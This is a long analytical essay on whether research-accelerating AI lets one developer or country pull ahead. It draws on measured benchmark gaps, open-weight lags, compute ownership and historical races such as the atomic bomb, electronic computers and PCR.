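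Followers can copy a leader in many ways. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson writes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of how its results improved when it used more computing power to answer a question. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to make its R1 model. If a developer sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on the outputs. Rivals can also hire spies, break into computers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

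People carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some leave to found competitors. Trammell notes that automated researchers presumably won't be tempted to leave. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AIs have replaced the human staff, there would be no employees to leak the important secrets and no way for a human spy to join the company, so even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else. This assumes that the AIs keep the secrets and that nobody attacks the small nation or cuts off its trade. The argument also doesn't apply while the staff remain, because many people still know how the automated researchers work.

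A leading developer can extend its lead by spending its revenue on chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both an enormous source of revenue and the tool that is speeding up AI research, and says that Anthropic was especially far ahead in them in late 2025 and early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines a chip that costs $2 an hour to run but does the work of a skilled employee and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner could buy many more chips, which would improve its AI and earn still more. Rivals with ordinary AI would earn less from the same chip, so the leader could outbid them. Davidson thinks a leading company might buy the vast majority of the world's AI chips this way.

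Secrecy helps as well, but it conflicts with earning revenue. Selling its best model earns a developer money for more chips but also lets rivals study the model's outputs. The conflict is mildest for a developer that can sell an older model and keep a better one for its own research. Export controls let a government restrict its rivals' supply of chips without requiring its own companies to hide their models.

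### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson applies the same mathematics to national economies. If every country grows exponentially at the same rate, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large. But if AI and robots provide most of the labour, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce still more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger, as in the case of *p* = 2. For example, suppose two economies that don't trade with each other produce 60% and 40% of the world's output. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, it produces 86% of the total, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold, 98%.

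Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. He also considers several objections that apply even if it does.

Countries that trade with each other can grow as if they were one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To pull away, a single country would therefore first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

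No country makes everything it needs. Cutting off trade would force the United States to rediscover how to make ASML's chip-printing machines, for instance. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt both sides. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, the leader's share of the total would stay the same. A country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

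Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. AI would make thinking abundant, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI's advice to, say, German manufacturers, whose factories would then build the new robots. Those robots would build the next generation there too. Stopping this would mean blocking sales that make both countries richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. In the version he thinks most likely, the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

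A bloc that left everyone else behind would set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody tries. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a single country, because its government can prevent a breakaway, or allies who share an ideology.

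### From better AI to lasting power

The difference between having the best AI and having lasting power is clearest for a company. Davidson supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, the company would own more than the rest of the world after nine months. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year once human-level AI arrived. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would take almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because AI would be much better by the end of a software explosion than at its start.

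Factories may be slow to multiply even when AI is very capable, because companies still have to build and test prototypes. A six-month lead in software gives the leader only six months of extra experiments and construction. If factories double once a year, the leader can expand its factories by about 40% in that time, even if its AI is 64 times as capable as the follower's. Vinding similarly distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would be no faster and they would have no more energy.

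But a leader wouldn't have to outbuild its rivals if it could stop them from catching up. Davidson suggests that a company might sabotage other developers with cyberattacks or lobby for regulations that favour it, neither of which requires many factories. A country could also use a temporary lead to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest while it was ahead could stay dominant after others had caught up with its technology.

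## What do the measured gaps between developers and countries show?

Each new leader in the public rankings has stayed at the top for a much shorter time than GPT-4 did in 2023. If one developer were already pulling away from the others, its models should be staying at the top for longer.

### Developers take turns at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Using Epoch AI's data, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

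These figures count models rather than companies, so they overstate how often one company overtook another. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 replaced o1-mini and o3-pro replaced o3, but OpenAI made all four.

Some changes in the lead were also too small to be certain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead at the end of March 2025 with 144.6 points, and o3 replaced it 16 days later with 147.1. But the 90% confidence interval for Gemini's score ran from 142.6 to 147.3, so o3 may not have been better. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

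This is evidence against a runaway leader so far, at least among released models. Either AI has not sped up AI research enough to put one developer far ahead, or it has helped several developers at about the same time.

### Free models are a few months behind

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and change it. If open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, a leading developer can't keep an ability to itself for long.

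Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than the best open model available that day.

This method favours open models. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI randomly resampled them many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows from four months to six. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

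The gap may be even longer than six months, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. This may be because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

Tests of hacking ability show a similar lag, but this one has shrunk. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On longer attacks against simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

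AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and they contain no active defenders. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with AISI's American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was significantly less capable than the best closed models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones on Epoch's own cyber index. These tests differ, so the gap may not have widened again, but there is no clear sign that it is closing.

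| Comparison | Period | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI's general index | 3 months |
| Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open and closed models | Open models of January to September 2025 | AISI's cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models | Open models of 2026, up to June | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
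| Open and closed models | October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| China and the United States | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI's general index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

### How far behind is China?

Nearly all of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American models are closed, so the gap between the countries is largely the gap between open and closed models. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI nevertheless found that Chinese models lagged by seven months, longer than the lag for open models. This is partly because Epoch counted a Chinese model as equal only if it scored within one point of the American model. American open models, such as Meta's Llama series, also helped shorten the lag for open models but not for Chinese ones. Every model that had led the index since 2023 was American.

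The measured lag fluctuates because companies release models only every few weeks or months. If Chinese companies release nothing better for 60 days, the lag grows by 60 days, and then a single release can remove most of it. The longest lag was the 14 months between GPT-4's release and that of the first Chinese model to beat it, in May 2024.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% a month earlier. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. But a percentage gap in test scores doesn't measure the gap in ability or show how far behind China is in time.

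The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in the same week of April 2026 as GPT-5.5. Kimi scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. Kimi was only 4% behind, but the 6.6-point gap amounts to nearly six months of progress. If Epoch AI had set its scale so that every score was 100 points lower, the same two models would be 11% apart.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. At the end of November 2026, the leading American model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, was Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, which is 28% lower. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its mix of tests, partly in ways that lowered Chinese scores. So the figures of 3% and 28%, seven weeks apart, don't show that China suddenly fell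 behind. Lags in months are easier to compare, and most estimates for 2026 are between four and seven months.

### What computing power explains

American developers have far more chips than Chinese ones, so it is surprising that the gap isn't larger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an IFP estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP expects this to give the United States a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past. It estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, saves China about six and a half months, enough to explain nearly all of the difference between the expected lead and the measured gap.

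Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. If this relationship holds for other ratios, an advantage of *R* times as much computing power would produce a lead, before any copying, of about

$$L\approx 3.25\,\log_2 R\ \text{months}.$$

An American laboratory that gave up half of its chips would therefore lose only about three months of its lead. The estimate of copying also depends heavily on counting chips correctly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a case in which America has only five times as much computing power as China. In that case the formula gives a lead of seven and a half months, which is so close to the measured gap that copying would hardly be needed to explain it. The two ratios may measure different things, though, because each country divides its chips among many companies and uses.

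Direct evidence shows that followers learn from leaders. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had harvested about 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, explains their progress. A ChinaTalk article argues that distillation is only one benefit of being second. A follower can also read about methods that the leader has already tested, hear about them at parties in San Francisco, or wait until training data get cheaper.

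Copying may be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The American government has also restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months as a result, but this is a journalist's projection, not a measurement.

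### Where control is concentrating

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated, even as developers keep overtaking one another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It estimates that all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, and that their share had been falling.

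OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the AI chips they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. So no developer is close to using most of it, although OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

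Revenue may widen the difference, because it pays for more chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. Giving a model away helps it spread, but leaves its developer with less money to train the next one.

Developers also keep their most powerful systems, or parts of them, from the public. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic let selected partners use it to find and fix faults in their software. The model that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts was not available to outsiders at all.

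Public scores miss much of this. Epoch AI includes a model in its general index only if it has enough public test results, and dates each model from its release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

A developer that keeps its best research systems to itself can look as if it is losing its lead when it is not. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese laboratory finishes and releases an equally good one in October. The gap between releases is seven months, but the real gap is nine. If the American laboratory had waited until September to release its model, the gap between releases would have been one month and the real gap still nine. The real gap might even have been longer if the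 Chinese laboratory needed to learn from the American release.

A benchmark score also describes what one copy of a model can do. Two laboratories with equally good models would get the same score even if one had enough chips to run 16 times as many copies. The number of copies matters a great deal if they are doing research, though it matters little to someone who wants help with an essay.

### Who uses AI, and who gains?

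Most American firms don't yet use AI. The share that does rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the Census Bureau's survey question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. Nearly all of the other 78% could have bought a subscription to a leading model, so their obstacle is more likely to be finding a good use for AI than getting access to it.

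Large companies have expanded their use of AI faster, but with no clear rise in profits so far. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits may take longer to appear because companies often have to reorganise their work first. McKinsey's percentages can't be compared directly with the Census figures because the two surveys asked different questions.

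Scientists who use AI seem to gain a lot individually, while research as a whole becomes narrower. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and scientists engaged with one another's work about 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards topics that already have plenty of data.

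These comparisons don't prove that AI tripled anyone's output. Ambitious scientists with large laboratories may be more likely to adopt new tools, and would have published more anyway. Much of the AI in the study was also older and more specialised than today's language models, which may depend less on large datasets. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a research accelerator would help every field. If scientists move to where AI works best, questions with little data could get less attention than before, even as total output rises.

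### Three gaps that can move in opposite directions

Whether research-accelerating AI is concentrating or spreading depends on which gap one considers. The capability gap is the difference between the best systems that two developers or countries have. The access gap is the difference in what people can use, given what developers allow and what users can afford. The benefit gap is the difference in what people gain.

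Restricting a model can widen the gap in access even when developers remain equally capable. For instance, if every leading company gave its best hacking tools only to selected testers, the companies could be closely matched while the testers had much better tools than everyone else. Open models can narrow the gap in access. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack, but many more people could afford to use it.

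People can also benefit from a model they aren't allowed to use. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software faults, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is finding faults on a large scale. Everyone who installs the fixes is safer, including people with no access to the model. But attackers can use the fixes too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a free model six or seven months behind the frontier, could write working attacks for about $1,000 each by studying Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

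The size of the capability gap between companies doesn't determine whether the public shares in the gains. Someone worried about one company dominating the others should look mainly at capability, including that of unreleased systems. A health ministry deciding whether to build its own AI might care much more about whether it could buy access to someone else's and whether hospital staff would know how to use it.

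### Why today's gaps may not last

All of the lags above are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips, talent and help from AI. If the backward-looking gap is seven months, the forward-looking gap is also seven months if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did, but 14 months if it progresses half as fast.

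A constant lag in months can hide a growing difference in capability. If automated research tripled the leader's pace but not the follower's, the measured lag could be seven months both before and after the speed-up, even though the leader's advantage had grown from seven months of progress at the old pace to 21. A widening gap in index points would reveal this growth, if the leader had released its new models.

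If AI systems did the research, the number of researchers a laboratory had would also depend mainly on its chips. A company with a sixteenth of a rival's chips could run only about a sixteenth as many AI researchers. Today, a Chinese company with few chips can still hire excellent people. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that more than half of the leading AI researchers earned their first degrees at Chinese universities, and that a growing number of these graduates stay in China to work.

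On the other hand, automated researchers might be very good at working out how a rival's product was made. A follower could run them on an open-weight model only a few months old and copy faster than people can today. The public figures can't show which effect would be stronger, because they come from a period when people still did much of the research and followers could study most leading models soon after they were finished.

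## Which lessons from earlier races to invent carry over?

Most estimates put the United States four to seven months ahead of China in AI. A lead that short would have decided very few past technological competitions. Every rich country has electricity now, for example, and it makes little difference to any of them which was ahead in 1890. The atomic bomb is the usual counterexample. People who talk about an AI race often assume, without saying so, that AI is more like the bomb than like electricity.

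### Alexander's dilemma

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who oppose delaying AI because China might win. He argues that the races for electricity, cars and computers hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and that all developed countries ended up with the technology. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, but Edison's descendants don't dominate the world, and Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as the companies Benz and Ford founded.

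Nuclear weapons differed because a country either had them or did not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly less stealthy planes, but when it built the atomic bomb, they had only ordinary explosives, because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind still has AI, just a worse version. The exception would be if AI passed a threshold and began improving itself very rapidly, in which case a country six months behind might suddenly find that its rival had fusion power and starships. In 2023 he doubted this would happen, since computing power often limits progress.

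This makes it hard to argue both that AI is an ordinary technology, so there is no need to worry about controlling it, and that winning is so crucial that there is no time to make it safe. If AI is ordinary, the loser can copy the winner and catch up. If the threshold exists, losing might be a disaster, but winning might be too, because an AI that went from slightly to vastly above human ability overnight would give its makers no chance to correct its faults.

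The first half of the dilemma overlooks that a lead can matter without a threshold. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that America led in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. In the second, the German army still relied heavily on horses while the Americans had trucks. Other readers replied that Germany was short of oil and had a smaller industrial base, so its lack of trucks reflected a weaker economy. Alexander accepts that a lead might decide a war that happened during it. But if a major war breaks out once every 50 years on average, the chance of one starting during a seven-month lead is only about 1%, unless the lead itself tempts somebody to start one.

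Markets and standards can also prolong a lead. IBM's System/360 computers, first delivered in 1965, became so common that the Soviet Union gave up many of its own designs and built compatible machines. These appeared about seven years later and were useful, but they did not match IBM's.

Alexander's threshold is also unnecessary for a lead to matter. Two years later he helped write AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which expects an intelligence explosion without a sudden jump. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. If capability doubled every month, as in the earlier example, a six-month lead would be a huge advantage even though no sudden jump had separated the two developers.

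The second half of the dilemma holds up better. Someone who expects growth that steep has good reason to worry about control, because it leaves little time to fix problems. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity can still want to be ahead, for profit or as insurance against war. But neither can reasonably believe both that safety is optional and that losing the race is intolerable.

Alexander adds that even after a safe intelligence explosion, it might matter little who had won, because there would be so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live well. This seems too hopeful. Governments have mistreated people who posed no threat to them, and a ruler nobody could remove would have less reason to listen to anyone.

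### What earlier winners gained

Six earlier cases show how much races to invent can differ. The last column matters most for a research accelerator because it covers whether winning once makes it easier to win again.

| Case | Prize | Finish line | Follower's delay | Did winning speed up the winner's later research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Military power | Clear: a test explosion in July 1945 | Four years | Not enough to pull away |
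| Moon landing | Prestige | Clear: people on the Moon in July 1969 | No Soviet crew ever landed | Little |
| Human genome | Scientific credit, and income from selling data | Blurred: drafts in 2000, finished sequence in 2003 | None, since both teams announced drafts together | Yes, but it helped everyone else too |
| Electricity | Profits, then higher productivity | None | Years for the first power stations, decades for full use | Yes, but slowly and in many countries |
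| Electronic computer | Faster calculation, then a large industry | None for the technology as a whole | About two years in Britain, five in the Soviet Union | Yes, including research on computers |
| Polymerase chain reaction | Royalties and scientific credit | Fairly clear: a working method | About two years until publication | Hardly |

The atomic bomb gave the United States a monopoly for four years. The American lead on the hydrogen bomb was shorter: the first American device exploded in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion nine months later and a full two-stage design in 1955. If building the atomic bomb had greatly sped up American weapons research, the second lead should have been longer than the first. Spies helped with the first Soviet bomb, and the knowledge that such weapons were possible helped every later nuclear state.

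The Moon race had the most decisive result but the least lasting effect. All four test launches of the Soviet Moon rocket failed, and the Americans stopped going to the Moon in 1972. Apollo helped the young chip industry because its guidance computers used a large share of the first integrated circuits. But that benefit came from the effort, and would have been much the same if a Soviet crew had landed first.

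From 1998, the public Human Genome Project raced the company Celera to sequence the human genome. The public project released its data daily, while Celera sold access to its data by subscription. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes Celera had once held with genes that had always been public, and found 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development on Celera's genes. The terms of access therefore affected science, even though neither side clearly won and Celera controlled each gene for two years at most.

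### How two research tools spread

The electronic computer and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA, are the cases most like research-accelerating AI, because both sped up research in many laboratories. Computers also helped engineers design better computers.

The American army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in late 1945. Its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The ideas behind it spread almost at once. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann had described the design of a successor in a draft that colleagues passed around, and in the summer of 1946 the university taught a course on building such machines. Maurice Wilkes, who attended, went home to Cambridge and had a computer running by May 1949. A team in Manchester had already run a program stored in electronic memory in June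 1948, before any American team had a comparable machine. ENIAC's inventors applied for a patent, but they received it only in 1964, and a court struck it down in 1973.

American companies led the computer industry for decades, helped by military contracts and a large home market, but they did not monopolise the science that computers made possible. John Kendrew's group in Cambridge used Maurice Wilkes's computer to help work out the first three-dimensional structure of a protein, the kind of problem that AlphaFold now solves.

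Britain also tried secrecy. Its codebreakers began using electronic machines called Colossus in early 1944, nearly two years before ENIAC. After the war the government dismantled most of them and kept their existence secret until the 1970s. This kept the tool from rivals, but also from British scientists and companies.

Kary Mullis thought of PCR in 1983 while working for Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. The method repeatedly heats and cools a sample, and each cycle can double the amount of a chosen piece of DNA, so thirty cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. Cetus published the method in 1985, obtained patents in 1987 and worked with an instrument maker to sell machines that automated it. Laboratories around the world could soon do in an afternoon work that had taken weeks.

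For about two years, almost nobody outside Cetus knew of PCR, yet the company never came to dominate biology. In 1991, after failing to get its main cancer drug approved, it sold the PCR patents to Roche for $300 million, and Chiron bought the rest of the company. Copying DNA was only one step in developing a drug, and PCR did not speed up the slow steps. Most of the value of PCR went to its users, although economists who model patent races often assume that the winner gets the whole prize.

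Both tools spread partly because their owners could not make full use of them alone. Cetus had a few hundred scientists, while many thousands elsewhere could use PCR, so selling the technique made sense. A developer whose AI could also do the scientists' work would need outsiders less. It would still want their money, and perhaps their laboratories, but it could keep its best model private and lose much less than Britain did by hiding Colossus.

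### The race against a German bomb

The history of the atomic bomb is a good guide to how people act when they can't see a rival's progress, though it offers little help in predicting how AI will spread.

In 1939 it was reasonable to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write. It warned President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and its army began to organise uranium research that autumn.

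The German and American bomb efforts diverged in 1942. The German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. That summer the US Army took over the American programme, which became the Manhattan Project. It cost about $2 billion and employed over 100,000 people at its peak, while Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much. The Americans had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction by December 1942, which the Germans never did.

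The Americans learned only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American weapon, did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left when he heard that there would not be one. He is the only scientist known to have done so. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

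After the war, American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rival. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA's best guess was that it would have one in 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. Secrecy had even helped start the Soviet effort. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

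None of this shows that starting the Manhattan Project was a mistake. Even if an official in 1942 had thought Germany had only a one in ten chance of succeeding, a German monopoly would have been so terrible that the project was still worth its cost. But the same reasoning would have justified the project at one in a hundred, and every other country could have reasoned the same way. When defeat looks bad enough, almost any estimate of the rival's progress leads to the same decision, so nobody has much reason to check the estimate. The Americans could have reconsidered in late 1944, when they had the evidence, but by then the project had momentum and the bomb could be used against Japan instead.

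Today's AI developers know more about one another than the physicists did. They can test a rival's released model within hours and count many of the rival's chips. But a sudden gain from automated AI research would appear first in the models a rival keeps for internal use, which they can't test.

### When would a Manhattan Project for AI make sense?

Money alone would not have produced an atomic bomb much earlier. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), point out that if the United States had spent 40% of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts that separate teams could work on, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives.

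They say a problem of this second kind has a large "surface area", meaning that many people can usefully work on it at once. AI research reaches what they call the runway when its surface area is so large that a huge effort could produce AGI within several years. They sketch three possibilities. The runway may lie ahead, after more basic discoveries. Researchers may already be on it, if scaling up existing methods is enough. Or there may never be one, because a single cheap idea completes the work without a giant project. In 2020 they thought the first was most likely.

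Levin and Maas estimate the cost of such a sprint from two precedents, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Each took about 0.4% of American national income in its peak years, a share equal to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. That is 200 times the annual cost of the Human Genome Project and several thousand times the roughly $12 million of computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

Earlier races suggest several signs that the runway is near. Researchers would have a list of sub-problems and know how results improve with more data and computing power. Progress would depend more on equipment than on rare talent, and there would be several approaches to try in parallel, each quick to test. Laboratories would also start to seek and get far more money.

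Some of these signs have since appeared. Levin and Maas looked for a government to begin a sprint because they thought private companies couldn't afford one, but companies have since put far more than $80 billion a year into AI. That spending suggests investors believe in the runway, but much of it responds to demand from paying customers, who would want better AI even if AGI were decades away. Big spenders can also be wrong, as the American defence research agency DARPA was when it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what people would now call AGI. The basic ideas were nowhere near ready.

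A government that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI now would have to take over or combine what companies already have. Its extra money would help only if the companies were short of money rather than chips, electricity or ideas.

Levin and Maas worry most that incentives could change suddenly. While AGI looks distant, governments lose little by cooperating. Once a government decides it could sprint to AGI, it may reason that its rival could too, and start immediately in case the rival already has. The United States built the atomic bomb on this reasoning, which doesn't require anyone to want world domination. Levin and Maas therefore propose public measures of how close the field is to the point where a sprint becomes feasible. These measures could warn everyone in time, but announcing that the point had been reached might also set off the sprint. Levin and Maas accept that risk because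 they think it would be worse for each government to guess in private. The German case suggests that governments would also need to know whether a rival had started, which no measure of the field as a whole would show.

### Inventing a technology or putting it to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that, among great powers, the advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the country that adopts it fastest and most widely, which need not be the one that won the race to invent it. His example in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* is Britain, which he thinks overtook France and the Netherlands mainly because iron machinery and mechanisation spread gradually through its whole economy. He says people who study the Industrial Revolution tend to concentrate on cotton textiles instead, because that industry grew so fast.

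Suppose country A starts to use a new technology five years before country B, but it spreads to another 2% of A's firms each year and another 4% of B's. B catches up ten years after A began. After 20 years, 60% of B's firms use it, compared with 40% of A's. If A's head start is only seven months, B catches up after 14 months. If AI follows this pattern, the share of American firms that use it, 22%, matters more than the American lead on any benchmark.

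Ding draws on only a handful of historical cases, and Britain had other advantages, such as cheap coal. His argument also concerns the growth of whole economies over decades, so it does not rule out a decisive military advantage in the meantime.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view of AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is hardly a modest claim. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from the spread of those products, and argue that the last two take decades. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Similarly, 40% of American adults had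 used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. (That figure is old now, and dates from before AI agents were common.)

Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the dangers of AI come mainly from its use, so the speed of AI research matters less than people suppose. They expect companies to neglect safety as they race, as steamboat and mining companies did, and they expect regulation to stop this, as it did in those industries. They see less reason for countries to race this way. They point to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons, because a country that neglects the safety of its reactors mostly harms itself. The comparison has limits, since fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although countries have raced hardest over military technology.

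AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it may count a doctor who asks one question a month the same as one who asks 50 a day. Its better point is that AI laboratories face little regulation, understand the technology and can use a new model on the day they finish it. A tool that speeds up AI research can therefore affect who is ahead without first spreading through the economy.

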